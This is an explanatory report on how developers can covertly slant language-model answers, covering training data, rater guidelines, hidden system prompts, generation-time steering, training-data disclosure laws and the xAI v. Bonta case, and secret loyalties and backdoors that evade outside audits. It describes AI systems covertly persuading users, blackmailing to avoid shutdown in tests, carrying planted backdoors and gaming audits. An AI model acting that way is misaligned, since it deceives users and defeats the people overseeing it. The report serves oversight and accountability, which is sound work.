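# Undisclosed developer influence on language-model outputs and the limits of outside scrutiny

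## How developers shape what a language model says

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is and picking one of the likely ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The estimates depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on any text the company running the model gives it. Every answer therefore depends on many decisions by the people who built the model and the people who run it, and the user sees very few of those decisions.

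Undisclosed influence occurs when a developer, or someone inside the company, makes a choice that shifts a model's answers and nobody tells the people affected. To address this, some people want developers to publish their choices, some want inspectors inside the companies, and others would rely on competition and tests of the models' outputs. How well any of these remedies can work depends on where the influence enters and what traces it leaves.

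Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to favour one accounting program, Brand A, over a rival, Brand B. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the main assistants' official documentation in May 2026 and found no company that discloses an auction for placing sponsored content inside generated text. OpenAI puts labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers and states that they do not influence the answers, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, rules out ads altogether. But a developer that wanted to favour Brand A could do so at every stage.

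### Training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer assembles a huge body of text, called the corpus, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that contains enough pornography, abuse and junk that developers filter it before use. Mozilla's explainer on human decisions in AI development lists some of the rules behind C4, Google's popular filtered version: keep only English pages, and drop any page that has fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (it is probably code), or a word from a list of a few hundred obscene ones. The filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text, which its makers did not intend (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026, *From Bias to Positionality*).

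To help Brand A at this stage, a developer could keep the pages that praise it and filter out the complaints. This method would be clumsy. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) note in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* that corpora often run to hundreds of terabytes, so even developers don't fully know what is in them, and that it is extremely difficult to predict how an edit to the data will change the model.

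Synthetic documents allow finer control. The developer has an existing model write texts that look like ordinary web pages or stories, then trains on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. In staged scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained experimental models on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Although neither resembled the test scenarios, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and gains of this kind survived later rounds of training. Documents also taught facts better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

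For Brand A, the documents would be reviews, tutorials and forum threads in which the program happens to work well. None would need to contain a falsehood. The Claude experiments concern general conduct rather than products, so they only suggest how well this would work.

Next, the developer trains the model on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, which turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. Paid workers or another model write the examples, and their phrasing matters a good deal. When Kutasov and colleagues used about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant merely avoided the bad action, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics, it fell to about 3%. A developer working for Brand A would want sample answers that give good reasons for choosing Brand A, and each answer could look sensible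 by itself.

Developers then usually turn to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on scores given to its answers. In the common version, as Mozilla describes it, data workers follow the developer's instructions to rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the model can end up producing gibberish that scores well. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself does part of the ranking and also writes training conversations, using a long document on its intended values for both.

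A developer could bias this stage with a single sentence in the raters' guidelines. Suppose the developer instructed raters to prefer answers that recommend "established" software, and Brand A was the established one. The raters would then favor answers that recommend Brand A, without knowing why the instruction was there.

### After training

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator (the developer or a company building on its model) places before the user's message. It takes little effort to write, and the operator can change it at any time. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that most platforms keep it private and instruct their models to conceal it, whether for commercial reasons or to make attacks harder. *Position is Power* (2025) compared six commercial models and found that their descriptions of demographic groups were more biased when information about the group was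 in the system prompt than when the same information was in the user's message.

The Brand A instruction would be a line or two long, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of such instructions. In the experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine ranked those books higher, 22.4% of people chose one, close to chance. The share was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first, and reached 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade.

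When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, it still reached 40.7%, so concealment reduced its effect somewhat. Concealment also made the steering much harder to notice. Participants named the books they thought had been promoted, and the researchers scored each participant by the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The average score was 17.9% under open persuasion and 9.5% under concealed persuasion.

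Users have some defense against an instruction of this sort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test of 23 frontier models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after the operator mildly encouraged it. The new experiments added prompts that an ordinary user could type, and the most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged over ten open-source models. However, a user has to suspect something before typing such a prompt.

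Many chatbots also search before they answer. The system fetches web pages or other documents and gives them to the model, so whoever controls the search index and its ranking decides what the model has to work with. The developer could rank Brand A's site and its more favorable reviews near the top. Outsiders can do something similar without the developer's help by writing pages so that models pick them up. Qiu and Mei therefore distinguish between paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products, and steering by third parties. All three can produce much the same answer, though disclosure rules are a remedy for paid advertising, antitrust law for self-preference, and better security for third-party steering.

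The last opportunity comes while the model is writing. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, sets out how a company could steer the output at that moment without touching the weights. For each candidate word $w$ the model has a probability $P(w)$. The serving software adds a score $s(w)$, with strength $\lambda$, before it picks a word, and the new probabilities are

$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)}.$$

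A model about to name a program in an answer might give Brand A a probability of 30%, Brand B 50% and a third program 20%. A score that doubles Brand A's weight changes these to about 46%, 38% and 15%. Brand B still appears often, so readers can't detect the policy by noticing that a name is missing. A related technique acts further inside the model. The operator adds a learned quantity, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations as it runs. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested such vectors as a way to control the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries.

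### Who decides, and who can see

The groups that make these decisions can be small. The team that shaped ChatGPT's personality had roughly 14 researchers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report on an internal memo. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge many contributors but name Amanda Askell as the primary author, who wrote most of the text. Contractors working under these groups write and rank examples without necessarily knowing what the examples are for.

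The table applies the Brand A case to Camargo's comparison of steering methods and to the matrix in which Murray-Rust and colleagues list who shapes each layer. The entries on records are inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Who controls it | Record inside the company | What questioning the model could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus filtering | Pretraining and data staff | Filter code, lists of dropped pages | Gaps in what the model can say against Brand A |
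| Synthetic documents | Training researchers | The documents and the prompts that produced them | Oddly favourable "facts", perhaps fragments of the documents |
| Written examples | Post-training researchers, data workers | The examples and the writing instructions | A preference that persists across wordings |
| Reward model | Post-training researchers, raters | Rater guidelines, rankings, scores | The same persistent preference |
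| System prompt | Product teams, business customers | The prompt and its edit history | Sometimes the prompt itself, if it leaks |
| Search sources | Search and product engineers | Index, ranking rules, logs | The pages the answer cites, but not those passed over |
| Steering during generation | Engineers who run the service | Serving code and settings | A preference, with no hidden text to extract |

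An ordinary user has only query access, the ability to send prompts and read the answers. A business customer that reaches the model through an API, a connection for other software, also knows the system prompt it wrote and sometimes receives word probabilities, but it gets neither the weights nor the training data. An outside auditor normally has the same access but tests more patiently and uses better statistics. A regulator can read what the developer publishes and can see more only if it has the legal power to demand records. Inside access means access to the weights, the training data or the records of training.

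Query access can be enough to find the preference. Camargo proposes asking a model many times to compare Brand A with Brand B, and as many times to compare Brand B with Brand A, while controlling for the facts about each product. If Brand A keeps winning, something favours it. What the answers cannot show, in general, is which stage is responsible, and there is a short proof of this. Let $P$ be the original model's probabilities and $Q$ the slanted ones that the public sees. As long as $Q$ gives no weight to words that $P$ rules out, a company can set

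$$s(w)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

and the steering formula turns $P$ into exactly $Q$. Another company could train a model that produces $Q$ with no steering at all. The two systems answer every question with the same probabilities, so no number of questions will tell them apart.

The proof covers the worst case. Published weights, or a reference copy of the model to compare against, would narrow the possibilities. Camargo does not claim that any major provider steers its answers in this way. System prompts, search rankings and steering during generation all leave the weights unchanged, so an inspector who examined only the weights would miss all three.

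### Accident, policy and concealment

A chatbot may recommend Brand A because the brand has more pages on the web, without anyone having decided to favour it. This slant would be accidental, so there would be no instruction to find. Google meant its C4 filter to remove obscenity, for example, but the filter also removed text written in one dialect.

A documented choice is one that the developer publishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic has published a constitution. Anthropic argues that publication lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. However, Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that models commonly fail to follow such documents, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution.

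Other choices are deliberate but undisclosed, often for no sinister reason. Anthropic's own document about Claude's values went unpublished for a time. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss, a user, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in the system prompt but had been absorbed in training. Askell soon confirmed that the text was genuine, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. This shows that training can leave a readable trace, although a developer could hardly count on a user finding it.

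Some undisclosed influences are also designed to escape notice. The chatbots that concealed their sales pitch in the e-book experiment are a mild example. A more serious one would be a secret loyalty, a disposition that someone gives a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure. A choice that is merely undisclosed usually remains in ordinary guidelines, prompts and datasets because nobody had a reason to remove it, but a person who hides an influence has every reason to clean up or disguise those records. Finding undisclosed choices is therefore weak evidence about the chances of finding deliberately hidden ones.

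### Why the number of developers matters

Training costs keep thousands of firms from building their own models, so one firm's bias toward Brand A can be more than a nuisance to its customers. In 2023, Ji and colleagues wrote that some of the most advanced models required hundreds of millions of dollars and thousands of specialised chips. Qiu and Mei's survey names a dozen assistants from ten companies, which is a rough guide to the present market but doesn't measure market share. Some companies reach far more people than others. According to OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, a job notice for its personality and behaviour team, the team's research goes into products with hundreds of millions of users.

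Many products run on another company's model, so there are fewer independent sources than products. Mozilla gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. A firm that built a bookkeeping assistant on a model with the Brand A preference would inherit that preference and could not inspect the training that produced it. The firm could add its own instructions or fine-tune the model further, but fine-tuning does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. Mozilla notes, for example, that fine-tuning suppresses toxic content without fully removing it.

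Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Shah, Chooi and colleagues found in *Covert Influence Between Language Models* that a disposition can pass from one model to another through text in which people see no sign of it. Open models give people other than the developer some control, because anyone can download and modify their weights, but whoever adapts one still starts with a model shaped by the original developer's corpus and filters.

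## The case for public disclosure and what disclosure laws reveal

Most ways of favouring Brand A would leave a record inside the company and very little outside it, so the most direct remedy is to make developers publish more. Some of the documents campaigners want describe what went into a model, chiefly its training data. Others, called behaviour specifications, state how the developer intends it to behave.

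### Why publish

People who know who owns a newspaper can allow for the owner's interests when reading it, but chatbot users can't do the same because they don't know what the developer chose or why. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, made a version of this argument to a US appeals court in July 2026. In the brief outlined in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its lawyers argue that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how their systems work and what those systems do to public information. They argue that disclosure laws would loosen that control and let people make informed choices "as both consumers and citizens". The Institute's support carries some weight because it exists to defend free speech and the law at issue compels companies to speak.

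In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a group centred on Stanford, call openness about these companies' practices an essential public good. They think corporate governance, harm reduction and competition all depend on it. Companies make the core decisions about the technology, so people who study only the finished models will miss a good deal. The researchers also doubt that market forces will make companies more open about much of what they now hide.

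Civil-society groups tend to begin with the people who need the information. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point to copyright holders who can't check whether a company respected their wishes, privacy regulators who can't tell whether it used sensitive data, and researchers who can't study what the models learned from. They write that developers used to publish more, until competition and the fear of lawsuits made them secretive. They answer the complaint that disclosure is too burdensome by noting that small open-source teams had already published good summaries of their training data, so rich companies could presumably do the same.

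An article in Tech Policy Press compares such summaries with nutrition labels, drug disclosures and car-safety rules, all of which manufacturers fought at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the summaries are harder to check than a nutrition label, which a laboratory can test against the food. Nobody can recover a whole training corpus from a chatbot's answers, so the public has to take the developer's list largely on trust.

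Published commitments about behaviour are easier to check. If a developer promises that its chatbot will treat politicians even-handedly, anyone can ask it the same questions about two politicians and compare the answers. A critic who finds that the answers lean one way can then also say that the company has broken its promise.

### What developers publish by choice

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as their largest sources of licensed data or the energy they used in training. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

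The 2025 average is not directly comparable with the 58 from 2024. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, as it explains in an article for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and made several of them harder to meet. It also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, though the 2024 average covers a different group of 14 companies.

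Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to report on their own practices, but only 30% did in 2025. The team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a refusal to submit one. But part of the decline in scores is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not. The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest.

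A high score means that a company publishes a lot, not that its statements are true or its model impartial. A few indicators do bear on undisclosed influence. For these, the team looks for the system prompt, the behaviours the developer permits and prohibits, and the instructions it gives to people who write training examples. A developer that published those instructions honestly would expose a good deal of deliberate slant. However, the indicator for instructions covers only the five largest sources of human-written data, and a small set of examples could easily fall outside them.

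OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the best-known behaviour specifications, both address hidden agendas. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or the omission of viewpoints. Anthropic writes that Claude should not pursue hidden agendas or give Anthropic's interests special weight in its advice. Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to be able to regard Claude as fair.

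These promises are worth having in writing, but outsiders still can't verify a lot. Both documents describe how the assistant should act, but not which examples the company trained on or whether an employee added some that contradict the published text. Readers also can't be sure the text is complete, since Anthropic trained Claude on a document about its values for some time before publishing it. Departures from the text are hard to interpret because models often fail to follow their specifications for innocent reasons. A model that favoured a politician only when a rare trigger was present would also pass almost every check an ordinary user might think of.

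### Two laws on training data

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers who offer Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, and it applies to systems released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the duty covers data for fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but that the legislature never specified how detailed a summary has to be. The statute also contains no penalties, so the state's attorney general would probably have to bring a case under California's general unfair competition law.

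The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind all the main chatbots. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an official template. The European Commission released the template in July 2025 and describes it as a "common minimal baseline" (*Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). Providers tick a size range for each kind of data. They then describe public datasets, private datasets from other parties, material they crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and, in section 2.6, any other sources. A final part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

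Companies were slow to comply. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that in the lab's preliminary view still lacked one. The timing suggests that the threat of enforcement led companies to publish summaries when voluntary requests had not.

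The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and 24 August according to other accounts. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined, and the Office can follow up by evaluating a model itself.

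The published summaries do not contain much detail. The lab grades each one for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. Most summaries from the large developers get around a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness. The best grades go to small or public-interest projects such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative. A developer's openness on one measure is evidently a poor guide to its openness on another, since IBM came top of the Stanford index but appears on the lab's December list of missing summaries for several of its Granite models.

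### Would a summary reveal a slanted dataset?

Suppose a developer's staff write 3,000 example conversations in which the assistant speaks a little more warmly of one politician than of her rivals. The developer fine-tunes its chatbot on them and tells nobody. None of the conversations contains a falsehood. Each is about 500 tokens long, tokens being the words and pieces of words in which developers measure text.

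The table lists AB 2013's twelve items and how this developer could answer them. The list comes from the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

| Item the developer must cover | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | The web, licensed data, and data from our own staff |
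| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | They make its answers more helpful |
| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, including example conversations |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Yes, because of the web data |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Some of them |
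| 7. Whether there is personal information | Yes, because of the web data |
| 8. Whether there is aggregate consumer information | Same answer as before |
| 9. Any cleaning, processing or modification, and its purpose | Filtering for quality and safety |
| 10. When the data was collected | A range of years, still continuing |
| 11. When the datasets were first used | At most, one more date |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes, as most developers already do |

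Only the second item puts any pressure on the developer to disclose the slant. If the developer had to list the 3,000 conversations as a separate dataset and state their purpose, it would have to reveal the slant or mislead the public. But the law allows a high-level summary, so the developer can describe all its datasets together and give a purpose that fits the whole collection.

Developers already answer this way. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI says the purpose of its data is to help the systems "better understand human language and the world", and that some of the data comes from "human trainers and researchers". The 3,000 conversations would fit that description as written. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) discloses that the company commissioned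 some datasets but explains their purpose by reference to its mission of uniting emotional intelligence with raw intelligence.

Anthropic's summary is longer. Johnston reviewed it item by item in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* and thought it perhaps the best of its peers, but concluded that it still falls short of the statute. For instance, Anthropic puts the amount of data at "billions of tokens", although Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. For the collection dates, it refers readers to its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, but Johnston could not find the dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also writes that its datasets may include consumer information to the extent that the sources contain it, which would be true of any dataset. The listed types of data include human preference data, a category broad enough to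 cover rankings that favour our politician.

These early examples will probably influence other companies. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to base their own summaries on what OpenAI and Anthropic had posted.

The European template has more fields, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills seven pages. For text, OpenAI ticks the largest size range, more than 10 trillion tokens. The 3,000 conversations come to about 1.5 million tokens, or one part in nearly seven million of 10 trillion, so they could not change which range OpenAI ticks. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl. The field for the most relevant domain names OpenAI crawled lists only categories, such as academic repositories and community sites.

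The conversations belong in Section 2.6. In its two-sentence entry there, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors produce data to make its models better at many kinds of task, and gives the example of working with experienced professionals on data about real-world knowledge work. If one of OpenAI's models had written the conversations, they would come under synthetic data instead, where the company mentions using specialised models for "targeted training objectives". A reader would learn nothing about the politician from either passage.

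A developer may also be able to add the conversations in a later update without publishing a new summary. OpenAI, for example, states that its account of the types and quantities of data applies to GPT-6 Astra and to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. California requires a new summary after a substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning, but only if the change materially affects the system's functionality or performance. A developer could argue that a slightly warmer tone about one politician doesn't materially affect either.

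The summary for the Grok models from SpacexAI, formerly xAI, is a fairer test because it covers a model that the company made by fine-tuning an earlier one. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for Grok 4.6, discloses that the additional training data included anonymised records of work in Cursor, a programming tool. So a summary can reveal a particular fine-tuning source when the developer chooses to name it. But "included" doesn't rule out other data, and in section 2.6 the company writes only that employees and tutors create training data where suitable data doesn't already exist. Elsewhere it writes that it continues to refine the model on new data after the cut-off date of June 2026. The company could add the politician's 3,000 conversations at that stage, and every statement in the document would still be true.

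The same summary is more helpful about accidental slant. SpacexAI says it trained on posts, images and videos from X, the social network it owns. Someone who thinks opinion on X leans a particular way has a reason to test whether Grok leans the same way. The company does not give X's share of the data, so the size of any effect is unknown. The list of sources could prompt this test because the sources were large and the company had no reason to hide them.

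A stricter regulator could get more out of the existing template. Section 2.6 calls for a narrative description of the data, and the AI Office could refuse two-sentence answers. It could also require providers to list in-house datasets one by one and attach the instructions given to the writers. That would at least make providers comparable, which they are not now. Maynard compared the published summaries and found that Google answered only three of the template's six questions about sources.

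Even then, a developer that wanted to hide the conversations could leave them off the list or describe them as general practice in political discussion, and readers could not detect the lie. The written statement would still have some value. An employee who knew about the conversations could point to a specific falsehood, and a regulator that later obtained the training records could check the statement against them. Johnston suggests that California's legislators may have wanted this kind of paper trail. A few developers publish the training data itself, which allows a much more direct check.

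### xAI v. Bonta

How much detail California can demand now depends partly on the courts. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently block its enforcement, according to Goodwin (2026). Simpson (2026) lists claims under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects speech; its Fifth, which forbids the government to take property without compensation; and its Fourteenth, which guarantees due process.

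xAI argues that California's disclosure law forces it to speak about how it builds Grok and must therefore meet strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. It also claims that the state is trying to influence what its models say by targeting the data behind them. As evidence, it quoted a complaint about biased data, but the complaint came from a labour federation's arguments for the bill, not from a legislator or the bill itself.

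Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court disagreed. He reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they give customers facts about a product. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He was tempted to use an easier test for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising. He also found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. He wrote that some people might choose a model because of perceived political bias in its datasets, and that they are entitled to do so.

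xAI says its choice of datasets is a trade secret, valuable because rivals don't know it. In its complaint, xAI argues that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and that xAI would do the same in reverse (reported by PPC Land). Publication would destroy the secret, so xAI calls it a taking of property. The law reaches back to 2022, which may help this claim because, as Sokhansanj notes, a company building a model before the statute existed had more reason to expect confidentiality.

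Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, xAI had offered generalisations about the industry and had not shown that its own datasets were distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries without apparent harm. Their example weakens xAI's case considerably, though mainly because those summaries contain so little.

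xAI argued that the statute is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and because its twelve items are not a complete list of what a developer must disclose. Bernal answered that the twelve specific items make the meaning of a high-level summary clear enough, and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. He left some questions for later, such as whether data for "development" differs from data for "training".

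On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on its speech claim but had not shown that it was likely to win, and he said that fuller evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused the proceedings in his own court during the appeal, but developers still have to comply with the law.

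*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI, in its reply on appeal, contends that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors. California responds that the law calls only for general descriptions, and that these help people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias. More general summaries weaken xAI's claim that publishing them would harm it, but they are also less useful for finding biases. The published examples weaken California's argument further, because a consumer worried about political slant would learn little from any of them beyond the reference to X.

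A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information would end. But the panel as a whole seemed doubtful about xAI's case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The judges cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change.

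Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the climate decision, also from November, allowed California to make companies report greenhouse-gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. Most of AB 2013's items ask for facts about a developer's own data, which seem closer to the reporting the court allowed. A rule that made developers assess the political bias of their datasets might be closer to the reporting it blocked, but would do more to expose the politician's 3,000 conversations than anything now in the statute.

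The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, not the constitutional claims, but its reasoning could affect laws well beyond AB 2013. Sokhansanj warns that accepting xAI's theory of speech would cast doubt on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, and on disclosure rules in finance and public health. Legislators can more easily write laws that avoid the trade-secret claim. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state keeps trade secrets out of its own public reports.

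## The case for inspection inside the developer

Using inspectors bound to secrecy would avoid much of the conflict between disclosure and trade secrets. They could read the 3,000 conversations that favour the politician in our example, and the instructions the writers received, without revealing them to rivals. They also wouldn't have to rely on the developer's description of its data.

The strongest reason to send inspectors into the developer is that some people will try to hide what they have done from readers of the published documents and from anyone who tests the chatbot. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, accept that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty the developer admits to. They argue that secret loyalties need technical defences because their makers design them to escape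 such oversight. Many of those defences require data or weights that only the developer has.

### Secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues call a model's loyalty secret if someone caused it intentionally and did not disclose it to the operators, auditors, users or others affected. The actor whose interests it advances, called the principal, could be a government, a company or one of the developer's own executives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, had already listed such loyalties among the ways AI could help a small group seize power, but the definition also covers much less serious cases. For example, a developer that secretly trained its chatbot to recommend Brand A would have made it secretly loyal to Brand A's maker.

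Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two dimensions Kwon and colleagues use to classify these models. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates. It may depend on one narrow trigger, or the model may look for opportunities to act on it in every conversation. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself once the loyalty is active. The table applies both dimensions to the politician.

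| | The model does one fixed thing | The model chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Only after a trigger** | A code phrase makes it praise her | A code phrase makes it work out how best to help her |
| **Whenever it sees an opportunity** | It praises her when it judges that praise would help | It looks for ways to help her in any task, from news summaries to hiring advice |

An ordinary backdoor belongs in the top-left cell because the attacker chooses both the trigger and the model's response during training. In the bottom-right cell, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model has to recognise opportunities, judge the risk of getting caught and choose an action. Detection methods that search for a shortcut from a particular trigger to a particular output may find nothing in that case, because neither is fixed.

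A model's loyalty has to be to somebody, and relatively few actors have the means and motive to corrupt a leading model: some governments, some large companies, the developer itself and the people who run it. Inspectors can check one by one whether the model gives any of them special treatment, whereas they couldn't list every phrase that might trigger a backdoor. A broad loyalty is probably also harder to train than a simple backdoor, since the model has to apply it in situations the training examples never covered, but how much harder is an open question.

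Sceptics can fairly call the bottom-right cell speculative. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry about this threat in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, but concede that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, catastrophic harm depends on three conditions holding at once, including that the principal can train the model to be loyal at all. The concession about current models may already be out of date, since Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that rogue OpenAI agents have hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That attack is some evidence of what agents can do unsupervised, but not of whether anyone can make them loyal.

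The objection has less force against narrow loyalties. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already trained such loyalties into openly available models. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting malicious text in public code repositories that the company used for training. Someone on the developer's staff could have done this much more easily. Kwon and colleagues also cite xAI's Grok, a deployed model that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, though xAI said this was unintended.

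Banerjee and Aarne consider a consistent political bias the least worrying form of subversion because standard tests would find it fairly easily. The case for inspection inside the developer is much stronger if the bias appears only under rare conditions, or if people want to know who put it there.

### Why questioning the model is not enough

The fullest argument for wider access predates most of the work on secret loyalties. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed that outside auditors of the leading commercial models had mostly been limited to querying them. They compared this to evaluating software without reading its source code.

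Their main complaint is that nobody can try all the possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Suppose the chatbot favours the politician only when a prompt has some feature that appears in one prompt in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of meeting that feature even once:

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

Favouritism that appears in one in a million answers would occur about 100 times a day in a service that answers 100 million prompts a day. An auditor may find a fault by questioning the model, but no finite number of questions can prove that the model has none unless the auditor makes further assumptions about it.

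The answers an outside auditor gets can also be misleading. A developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor who can only query the model can't separate it from any filters on its inputs and outputs, so a clean answer may come from a filter. Asking the model why it answered as it did doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give often don't match their actual reasoning.

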